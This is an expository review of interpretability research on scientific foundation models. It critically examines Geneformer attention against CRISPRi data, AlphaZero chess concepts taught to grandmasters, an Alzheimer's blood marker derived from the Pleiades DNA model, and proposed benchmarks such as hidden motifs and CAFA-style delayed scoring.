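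CRISPRi can separate these cases. It turns down one chosen gene in a living cell, so researchers can measure which other genes change. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used published CRISPRi measurements to test the attention weights. For each of 280 genes turned down in K562 cells, it ranked about 2,000 other genes by Geneformer's attention and calculated how well the ranking picked out those that changed. The average AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ranking the genes by simple correlation, which needs no neural network.

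### One number per gene

Kendiukhov then tried even simpler rankings. Variance measures how much a gene's activity differs from cell to cell in the untreated cells. He also combined variance with average activity and the share of cells in which the instrument detected no copies of the gene. He repeated the tests with 1,251 genes turned down in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina:

| Ranking | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
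|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The numbers of genes vary slightly between rows. The K562 figure for variance, for example, comes from 151 turned-down genes instead of 280.

Variance produces the same ranking whichever gene someone turns down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It probably scores well because some genes react to almost any disturbance and others hardly react at all. An AUROC of 0.7 for attention is better than guessing, but a model could reach it by learning which genes react most often, without learning anything about regulation.

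The RPE1 result is the strongest evidence for attention. Attention outperformed correlation by 0.09, and the gap grew when Kendiukhov restricted the test to the 2,000 most variable genes, as in K562. But variance still did better than attention, and adding attention to the three statistics made practically no difference. When he compared each gene that changed with up to five unchanged genes that had similar statistics, attention's AUROC fell to 0.568 in RPE1 and 0.609 in K562. The K562 figure may reflect a little information about specific gene pairs, or imperfect matching.

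The comparison with correlation is less consistent. In K562 cells where other researchers had turned genes up instead of down, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. For genes turned down in K562, the paper describes the two as indistinguishable but elsewhere reports a 0.060 advantage for attention. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main result that attention adds nothing to the gene statistics.

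Geneformer's attention weights do contain some biological information. In later layers, high weights often match regulator-target pairs in the TRRUST database, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. A researcher who had compared the weights only with TRRUST could reasonably have reported that the model's attention reflects gene regulation. The CRISPRi test is harder to pass because it requires information that gene statistics alone can't supply.

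### Switching off heads and features

Kendiukhov also ranked all 324 heads by how well their weights matched TRRUST, and switched off the top-ranked ones. If these "regulatory" heads were responsible for the score of 0.704, switching them off should have lowered it. The score stayed at 0.704 without the top five or ten heads, and was 0.701 without the top 50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Switching off 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

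His SAE study seems to contradict this, because switching off single Geneformer features had more effect on the matching genes than on others. Kendiukhov suggests that heads are too coarse a unit and that the computation happens at the level of features. But the two experiments measured different outcomes:

| Switched off | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single Geneformer features | Change in the model's output at matching genes, compared with other genes | Median ratio 2.36 |
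| Single scGPT features | The same | Median ratio 0.98 |
| Up to 50 "regulatory" heads | How well attention predicts which genes change in real cells | 0.704 falls to 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | The same | 0.704 falls to 0.697 |
| "Regulatory" heads and equal numbers of random ones | Change in the model's output | 23 times larger for "regulatory" heads |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the feature experiment. The "regulatory" heads had a large effect on the model's output, but removing them did not make attention worse at predicting real cells. A component can therefore affect a model's output strongly without contributing anything to a prediction about biology.

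The structure of the network may also explain why random heads seemed to matter more. The starting score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance. If he calculated the later scores from the same layer, switching off heads in the layers after it could not have changed them, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Heads that match TRRUST are more common in late layers, while random heads occur throughout, so switching off random heads would have been more likely to change the score. Using layer 13 throughout would also explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about "regulatory" heads than it first appears, although the comparison with gene statistics doesn't depend on it.

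The feature result also has a simpler explanation than biological knowledge. A feature's label comes from the genes on which it is most active, and removing the feature mainly affects the places where it was active, so the test will show some specificity regardless of what the model knows about biology. A useful control would calculate the same ratio for sets of genes that activate the feature equally but share no known function. The scGPT figure may be too low because the experiment replaced every gene's real activity with the same value.

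### Labelled features and real regulators

The database entries that matched 52.4 per cent of the Geneformer features were mostly for pathways and processes. Out of 336,067 matches, 2,222 were with a regulator's set of targets in TRRUST, which is less than 1 per cent. (TRRUST is also much smaller than the main pathway databases.)

Kendiukhov tested for regulation directly, using CRISPRi measurements for 100 genes, 48 of which were regulators with known targets. He ran 20 cells per gene through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity differed from their activity in untreated cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. He then checked whether the genes that most strongly activate those features included more of the regulator's known targets than expected by chance. They did for only 3 of the 48 regulators.

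In the multi-tissue experiment mentioned earlier, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. The best SAE succeeded for 5 of the 48 regulators, none of them among the original three. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, even a model that had learned nothing about regulation would produce two or three successes on average. Chance could also easily explain the improvement from three to five.

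Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAE. His experiment makes the SAE's training data a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the test itself, because both versions used the same treated cells and the same incomplete list of targets.

The 52.4 per cent figure needs a control too. The study doesn't report how many features would match the databases if the SAE had been trained on an untrained Geneformer. Such a network might still produce some matches, because Geneformer receives genes in order of activity, and genes with related functions can have similar positions in that order. For example, the many genes for ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, tend to be near the top. As a second control, researchers could group genes by how strongly their activity correlates, without using a neural network, and count how many groups match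 a database entry.

### Could any model have passed?

A negative result means more if the test is known to detect the knowledge when the model has it. Kendiukhov acknowledges that his attention study has no decisive control to show this. He points out that the tests did detect differences between cell types and between kinds of score, but that does not show they would detect the knowledge.

In brain tissue, he checked several methods against databases of known regulator–target pairs. Attention had an AUROC of 0.524, while GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two programs designed to work out gene networks, scored 0.523 and 0.526. Since even the specialised programs did only about as well as guessing, the databases may be a poor match for the tissue, as he notes.

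Two further experiments would make the CRISPRi results easier to interpret:

- Apply the test for known targets to the measured changes in gene activity, without Geneformer. If the genes that really changed matched TRRUST for only five of the 48 regulators, no model could be expected to do much better. If they matched for 30, the failure would much more clearly be Geneformer's.
- Simulate cells with a planted regulatory network, train a small model on them that includes experiments in which genes are turned down, and run the same tests. This would show how many regulators the tests can find in a model that had a fair chance to learn them.

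Both of Kendiukhov's papers are single-author preprints. The second uses the same model, source of CRISPRi data and database of regulators as the first, so it is not an independent replication. The RPE1 experiment repeats the main result in another cell type, but within the same study. Posner and colleagues cite a separate study that offers some outside support. In it, single-cell foundation models predicted the effects of such interventions no better than simpler methods did. That study tested the models' predictions, so it is evidence about what they learned but not about whether attention or SAE features reveal it.

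The evidence that these models lack regulatory knowledge is therefore weaker than the evidence about the orbit network, where the oracle showed that good predictions would have passed. But even without replication, there is a strong case against inferring regulatory knowledge from features that match pathways. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so an SAE could find such features, and removing them could affect the matching genes, even if the model had learned only which genes are active together and not which gene controls which.

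## Testing claims of new knowledge: chess concepts and an Alzheimer's blood marker

If a model has learned something that nobody knew before, researchers can test whether the knowledge is useful to people, even though they can't check it against Newton's law, a database or experts' criteria. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to teach grandmasters chess concepts from a network that plays better than any person. Two companies used features of a DNA model to design a simple blood measurement for Alzheimer's disease, then tested it on people from another study.

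### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that people lack.

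They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations. In any position, the search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The method looks for a direction that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible. (In practice it also has to exclude a v made up entirely of zeros, which would satisfy every condition.)

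Take an invented network with three activations:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so v = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the conditions. This direction might represent how active White's pieces are, or anything else the chosen line increases. For concepts a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

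Schut and colleagues mainly used a layer with 16,384 activations, and a single position provides far fewer conditions. Some direction will therefore nearly always fit those conditions, whether or not it represents a concept. They added conditions from rejected lines that branch off later, which narrows the choice of direction but doesn't remove the problem.

They also tested the method on concepts that people already know. Directions learned from labelled positions satisfied 99 per cent of the conditions on new positions when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92 per cent when it was a strategic theme, and 76 per cent when it came from Stockfish, another chess program. When they strengthened the direction for a strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the method can find directions the network uses, at least for known concepts.

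### Teachable and new

To find complex concepts, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Two filters then removed most of the resulting directions.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected more positions in which the direction scored the chosen line above a rejected one at every step. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's in less than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

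As a control, other students practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less on the concept than students who practised on it, so the concept positions were useful training material. But the students who practised on a concept also improved more on random positions than the control group did, so some of what they learned must have been useful beyond the concept.

The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score was the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.30 and 0.25 would give a score of 0.05. They kept a concept only if the score was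 positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score is weak evidence that a concept is new. The method extracts concepts from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games may reconstruct a concept better than directions from human games, even when people already know the idea. Players can also understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games. A useful control would be to extract concepts from human games in the same way and count how many pass the novelty filter.

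### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the final test, although the results don't identify them individually. Each received three or four concepts, different from the other players' concepts, and went through three phases:

1. Solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. Study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations.
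3. Solve four new puzzles for each concept.

Puzzles were assigned at random to the first or third phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third.

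The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of puzzles each player solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

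(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the counts give 9.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One of the failures involved giving up material for more space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle but rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

### Did they learn the concepts?

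Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, but the error doesn't fit the published counts. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. An error of 0.32 would still give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, which excludes zero. A cruder test, which counts only whether each score rose or fell, gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

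The players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but the study can't show that the concepts were the reason, because nobody practised without them. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player could learn that the answer is often a quiet or strange-looking move, and look for one in every new puzzle. That habit would raise the player's score even if they had learned nothing about the individual concepts.

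Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level are less susceptible to it because they already look for unusual ideas routinely. That is plausible. However, the student networks also improved on random positions after practising on a concept, and grandmasters could have improved in a similarly general way.

A study could include a control without recruiting more grandmasters. Each player could practise a randomly chosen half of the concepts and then solve new puzzles on all of them. A general habit of looking for strange moves should help players with both halves, whereas knowledge of the concepts should help mainly with the half they practised.

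It would require many more puzzles, though. Suppose players would solve 35 per cent of the puzzles for unpractised concepts, because of the general habit, and 47 per cent for practised ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the experiment would need about 260 puzzles of each kind, even if the results on different puzzles were independent. The four players attempted a total of 51 puzzles in the last phase. Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

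Another drawback of scoring by AlphaZero's choice is that any other move counted as wrong, even if it was nearly as good. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else. A strong chess program from another developer could measure how much each move improved or worsened the position. This would show whether the players' chess had improved or they had only become better at predicting AlphaZero.

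The study avoids one problem of automated labelling, because its test doesn't depend on a description of the concept. A player can pass by finding good moves without being able to explain them. As a result, though, nobody can say exactly what the successful players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common.

### DNA fragments in the blood

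Strong chess programs can evaluate a move. In medicine, researchers have to wait for diagnoses and compare patients with healthy people, so a useful new idea is harder to recognise.

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of protein, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it up. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026) explains that about 147 letters of DNA wrap around each cluster and another 20 or so lie next to it. The most common fragment is therefore about 167 letters long. Fragments from tumours are generally shorter, and researchers already use fragment length to look for several types of cancer.

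The fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Different cell types have different patterns of these marks, so the patterns can indicate which cells are dying.

Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases, trained a foundation model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methyl groups. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports that Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood with high accuracy. Another network makes the prediction by combining Pleiades' activations for all the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, then combining the regions into a single result for the person. Its training data contained over 30 billion fragments from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

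### Nine features that follow length

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), researchers from Goodfire and Prima Mente investigated what the prediction depends on. They first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately.

They then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and the activity of all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease.

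This is a good reason to investigate fragment length, but it doesn't prove that Pleiades uses it. In the test with planted decision trees, SAE features ranked by contribution were no better than chance at identifying the fields in the rule. Length is also easy for a network to represent, since it is just how far the input continues, so even an untrained copy of Pleiades might contain features that track it.

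The features could partly reflect methylation. Pleiades receives each DNA letter as one item and each methyl group as another, so a fragment of 167 letters with five methyl groups makes an input of 172 items. Longer fragments also have room for more methyl groups. Researchers could separate the effects of length and methylation by comparing fragments of equal length with different numbers of methyl groups, and fragments of different lengths with the same number. Goodfire reports no such comparison.

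Goodfire also looked at how the activations change with length. Reduced to three dimensions, they form a U-shaped curve whose curvature changes at certain lengths, including 167 letters. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the model represents biologically important lengths in more detail. This argument is unclear because the post describes the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

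A more direct test would trim the fragments in the data and see whether the diagnosis changes. Another would switch off the nine features and compare the effect with switching off nine random ones. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* lists switching off the main signals to look for weaker ones as one of the project's steps. Neither account reports how much this changed the predictions.

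### From 2,478 measurements to 11

Goodfire then tested whether fragment length alone, without Pleiades, could detect the disease. For each of 354 regions of the genome, it calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA that wraps around a protein cluster. This gave 2,478 measurements per person.

To reduce differences between laboratories, they replaced each measurement with its rank among the person's regions. Suppose three regions have median lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. A laboratory whose method shortens every fragment by five letters will get 155, 160 and 165, but the ranks will still be 1, 2 and 3. Ranking doesn't help if the method affects some regions more than others. If it mainly loses short fragments, the first region's median might rise from 160 to 168, and the first two regions would swap ranks.

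With so many measurements and so few people, some measurements will differ between patients and healthy people by chance. Even if none of the measurements were related to Alzheimer's disease, about 124 would pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The researchers therefore drew 100 random samples from the training group, in which the same person could appear more than once, and selected measurements separately in each sample. They kept the 11 measurements that were selected in at least 90 of the samples.

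This removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people. It protects less against a coincidence across the whole group, because each sample contains on average about 63 per cent of the same 81 people. A permuted-label control, which shuffles the diagnoses and then repeats the entire selection, would show how serious this problem is.

The better protection is to test the result on other people. Goodfire used the 11 measurements in a logistic regression, a formula that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of measurements. It then tested the formula on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA. They differed from the training group mainly in age, in how doctors diagnosed them, and possibly in how laboratories handled their samples.

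For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to measures of methylation and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from:

| Signals in the classifier | AUROC on 25 people | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
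| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

*BioByte 146* (2026), from the newsletter Decoding Bio, gives an AUROC of about 0.82 for Pleiades, though not necessarily on the same people. A similar score wouldn't show that the simple classifier works as Pleiades does, because the two could detect different patients. Researchers would need to compare their predictions person by person.

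### What 25 people can show

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease and 13 did not, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one person without the disease. An AUROC of 0.78 means the classifier ranks the patient higher in about 122 of them. If one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the classifier would rank 13 more pairs wrongly and the AUROC would fall by about 0.08. That is more than the gap between fragment length alone and all three signals combined, so we can't tell from these results whether the other signals improve the classifier.

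The interval for fragment length starts at 0.56, just above chance, which is reasonable evidence that the length measurements contain some information about who has the disease. They could be barely useful or very good, since both 0.56 and 0.95 are compatible with the data.

Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than the kinds of marker earlier researchers had reported, but the intervals don't establish this. Fragment length scored 0.23 higher than methylation. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.55, so methylation could be slightly better.

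Both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people. If the same people were difficult for both, part of the error would cancel out and this interval would be narrower. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, the errors would need a correlation of at least about 0.5 for the interval for the difference to exclude zero. Goodfire could settle whether it does by calculating the interval directly from each person's two scores.

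Assuming independent errors, a test would need about 100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23, and nearly 400 if the true difference were half as large. The same 25 people were also used to compare six classifiers, and the best of several scores from a small group is likely to be somewhat too high.

Goodfire also chose the measures for the methylation and cell-type classifiers and used its own selection procedure, rather than testing the classifiers that earlier researchers had published. This may partly explain why the methylation and cell-type classifiers scored low. A fairer comparison would run the published classifiers, unchanged, on the same new patients.

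### Disease or sample handling

The test on the second group checked whether length measurements track an Alzheimer's diagnosis, but not why they do. Brain cells might release shorter fragments as the disease damages them, or immune cells' response to the disease might change how their DNA breaks up. Goodfire found that some of the chosen regions lie near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's, but says further work has to confirm whether the regions control those genes and whether this matters for the disease.

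The difference in fragment lengths could also arise after blood is drawn. Blood cells break down while a tube waits in a clinic, and the DNA they release changes the mix of lengths. If patients' samples usually wait longer than those of healthy volunteers, a classifier could detect the delay instead of the disease. It might even succeed on a second group of people if their clinics also left patients' samples waiting longer. The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's would then be a data artefact, even if the SAE had described Pleiades accurately.

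Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can show what drives a model's predictions, but not whether those signals come from disease biology or from how the data were collected, and that establishing a mechanism will take experiments. It also points out that both groups were small and came from a limited range of people and places, and that its confidence intervals are wide.

Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's, another brain disease, and got an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. The narrower interval suggests that this test included more than 100 people, if about half of them had the disease. The result makes it less likely that the classifier detects brain disease in general. It is weaker evidence against a handling effect, because a classifier that had learned how one set of clinics handled its samples would probably also fail on samples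 from elsewhere. A handling effect would be much less plausible if the classifier recognised Alzheimer's patients but not Parkinson's patients when both groups' samples had gone through the same clinics and laboratories.

Laboratories can test for handling effects without knowing what causes Alzheimer's disease. They could divide each person's blood between two tubes, process one after an hour and the other after a day, and check whether the classifier gives the same result for both. They could also process new samples from patients and healthy people in random order, without telling the staff which are which.

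### How new is the marker?

In 2025, before Goodfire published its results, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* described an earlier comparison of DNA fragments in the blood of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The fragmentation patterns differed noticeably between the two groups, and the review mentions that they might be used in diagnosis. Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied such patterns to Alzheimer's disease. That could still be true, but at least part of the idea was already in the literature.

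*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found no significant difference in overall fragment length. The median was 167 letters in 35 patients and 165 in 35 healthy people, with a p-value of 0.451, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large. Goodfire's result could still hold, because fragments could get shorter in some regions and longer in others while the overall median barely changed. The signal, if real, therefore depends on the chosen regions. Researchers need to test the same 11 measurements on new people, with the weights fixed in advance, instead of selecting new measurements for each group.

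Goodfire's *Life Sciences* web page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a stronger claim than the evidence from 25 people supports. The company's research post more modestly describes the work as an early proof of concept and a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. That is useful even if many of the hypotheses turn out to be wrong. Researchers could measure how much interpretability contributed by comparing it with a simple search through the known properties of DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so such a search might have found the same signal without looking inside Pleiades.

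Larger tests may settle some of these questions. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way, and it mentions laboratory experiments and a forthcoming publication. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, Pleiades itself is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom.

A new marker also has to improve on the tests doctors already have. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that the US regulator has cleared four blood tests since May 2025. The first measures two proteins linked to the disease, including pTau217. GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with a success rate of 89 per cent, which rose to 97 per cent when Prima Mente combined it with protein markers such as pTau217. This increase shows how much the proteins add to Pleiades. Doctors who already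 use the protein tests need to know how much fragment length adds to them, which requires comparing the proteins alone with the proteins plus fragment length in the same patients.

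## Benchmarks that unfamiliar domains would need

The chess and Alzheimer's studies each used a test designed for its own claims, so their results can't show which interpretability method works better. A benchmark would let researchers compare methods on the same data with the same scoring rule. Its designers first have to decide what the rule should reward, and three position papers give different answers.

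### What to ask of an explanation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for three properties. A claim about a network should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly different inputs point to the same mechanism. It should also be predictive, which means that researchers can use it to work out what the network will do in conditions they have not yet tried. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

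| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of them meets all three standards. The ratings are rough because the same method can produce claims that are not equally easy to falsify. One SAE could produce both "this feature fires on TGACTCA", which is easy to falsify, and "this feature has to do with regulation", which is not. Reproducibility is also an easy standard to meet, since a probe may find the same property every time in an untrained network.

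An example from the paper shows why prediction matters most. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish chooses the masculine form for the doctor, and researchers find a neuron that controls the choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting men or doctors, and both readings are falsifiable and reproducible. Testing a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would show which reading is correct. That sentence is easy to write, but a biologist studying an unlabelled DNA feature may not know which two readings to compare.

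Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. They ask how precisely the work specifies an action and how well that action has been tested, and they rate the grandmaster study highly on both. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A method for changing a language model's behaviour should also be compared with rewriting the prompt, which often works better.

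In an unfamiliar domain, the action will often be a laboratory experiment. Suppose biologists alter stretches of DNA in living cells, and 10 of the 50 picked by a method have an effect, compared with 4 of the 50 picked by a simple statistic. If larger tests confirm the difference, the method saves biologists work. But it could do so without describing the model correctly, just as fragment length could help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease even if Pleiades never used it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), which reports faults in two ways of explaining language models, warns that predictive accuracy can hide this kind of mismatch between an explanation and the model.

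The computer scientist David Bau objects that researchers should follow their curiosity, because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all work has to be useful immediately, and concede that many lines of interpretability research still lack decisive evidence that they do better than the alternatives.

Peng and colleagues argue that the right test depends on whether the researcher already knows the concept. SAEs have done badly when researchers name a concept first. In one comparison across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. This makes sense because an SAE's code can't contain more information about an input than the activations it came from. SAEs have done better at suggesting concepts that nobody had named. For example, researchers used one to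 find what predicts clicks on headlines, and its suggestions held up more often than those from several other methods.

Peng and colleagues also point out that a concept is easy to check once someone has named it. Researchers can label which headlines contain it and test the prediction again without the SAE. For DNA, this works if the concept is a string of letters that a computer can search for, but not if it is a function that only an experiment can reveal. The split between known and unknown concepts is also not clear-cut. In the planted decision-tree test, the investigator didn't know which fields mattered, and SAE features didn't help find them.

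All three papers propose reasonable goals, but none specifies a benchmark for a domain where nobody can check the answer by reading it. Five designs could partly fill that gap.

### Hide something biologists already know

Organisers could take concepts that a model learned from real data and hide them from the investigators. They might start with 30 known DNA motifs, test whether altering each one changes the model's predictions more than altering nearby letters does, and keep the 20 that pass. Without this test, investigators might fail to find a motif only because the model never learned it.

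Hiding the motifs is difficult, because any labelling model that has read about AP-1 will recognise TGACTCA. Organisers could use unpublished findings, or show the investigators recoded letters that a program translates back for the model. If A becomes C, C becomes T, G becomes A and T becomes G, then TGACTCA becomes GACTGTC. Four letters have only 24 possible codes, so an investigator could try them all. Proteins have 20 letters and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, although letter frequencies would reveal part of the code.

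The score would be the share of hidden motifs that investigators recover. A motif should count as recovered only if their description predicts where it occurs in new sequences, so that vague descriptions don't count. Claims about other motifs are harder to score because those motifs could be real but uncatalogued. To address part of this problem, investigators also receive an untrained copy of the model as a control, without knowing which copy is which. Any motif they claim the untrained copy has learned is a false positive.

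*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses a control of this kind to compare methods for auditing language models. The methods look for combinations of personal characteristics, such as age and sex, that affect a model's answers in ways the separate characteristics do not. The benchmark rebuilds real answers so that no combination has such an effect, and counts how often each method still reports one. It then adds known effects to measure each method's precision and recall.

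Hidden motifs would probably make the test too easy. Biologists tend to discover common motifs with strong effects first, and SAEs also find common features more easily than rare ones. A method that recovers 15 of 20 known motifs may therefore recover a much smaller share of the unknown ones.

Planted tests such as Pando already have part of this design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which researchers compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so they know both what the network computes and how. But nobody appears to have published a benchmark that hides naturally learned biological concepts from the investigators.

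### Wait for the database to grow

Biologists have used delayed scoring since 2010 to test programs that predict what proteins do. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), nobody knows the answers when the teams submit their predictions. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAFA*, describe how a round works:

1. The organisers release a large set of protein sequences.
2. By a deadline, t₀, each team submits a score for every protein and function it wants to pair. The functions come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary.
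3. The organisers wait while biologists publish experiments and curators add the results to databases.
4. At a later date, t₁, the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental annotations added since t₀.

In the second round, for example, the deadline was January 2014 and the organisers collected the new annotations in September, according to *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* (2016).

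A function in the Gene Ontology also implies broader ones, so a program that predicts "zinc ion binding" gets partial credit if the later annotation is only "metal ion binding". The organisers calculate F1 at cut-offs 0.01 apart on the teams' scores and report the best. They compare the programs with four simple baselines. One predicts the most common functions for every protein, and another copies functions from proteins with similar sequences. A third uses similarity between a protein language model's activations, and the last repeats the database's existing annotations that lack experimental support.

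The fourth round tested 148 methods from 70 research groups (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza et al., 2026, *On the state of protein function prediction*). Annotations accumulated over five years and covered 46,205 proteins. The methods did worse, and their rankings were less stable, on proteins that already had some annotations and later gained more of the same type. Explanations of well-studied proteins may face the same difficulty, since they would have to predict what biologists will add to an existing record.

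To adapt CAFA to interpretability, researchers would freeze a copy of Swiss-Prot and submit claims such as "the amino acids where this feature fires will turn out to bind a metal". The control would be other amino acids from the same proteins, matched for type and for how deeply they are buried.

The control also helps with missing annotations. If a share p of the claims is true and biologists test and record a share s of the true ones by t₁, the database will show only p × s of the claims as confirmed. Suppose it lists 30 of 2,000 claimed sites and 6 of 2,000 matched sites as confirmed. If biologists were equally likely to study both sets, s cancels out, and the claims are about five times as likely to be true as the matched sites, even though only 1.5 per cent of the claims were confirmed. The claims should stay sealed until t₁, because otherwise biologists might test the claimed sites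 more often.

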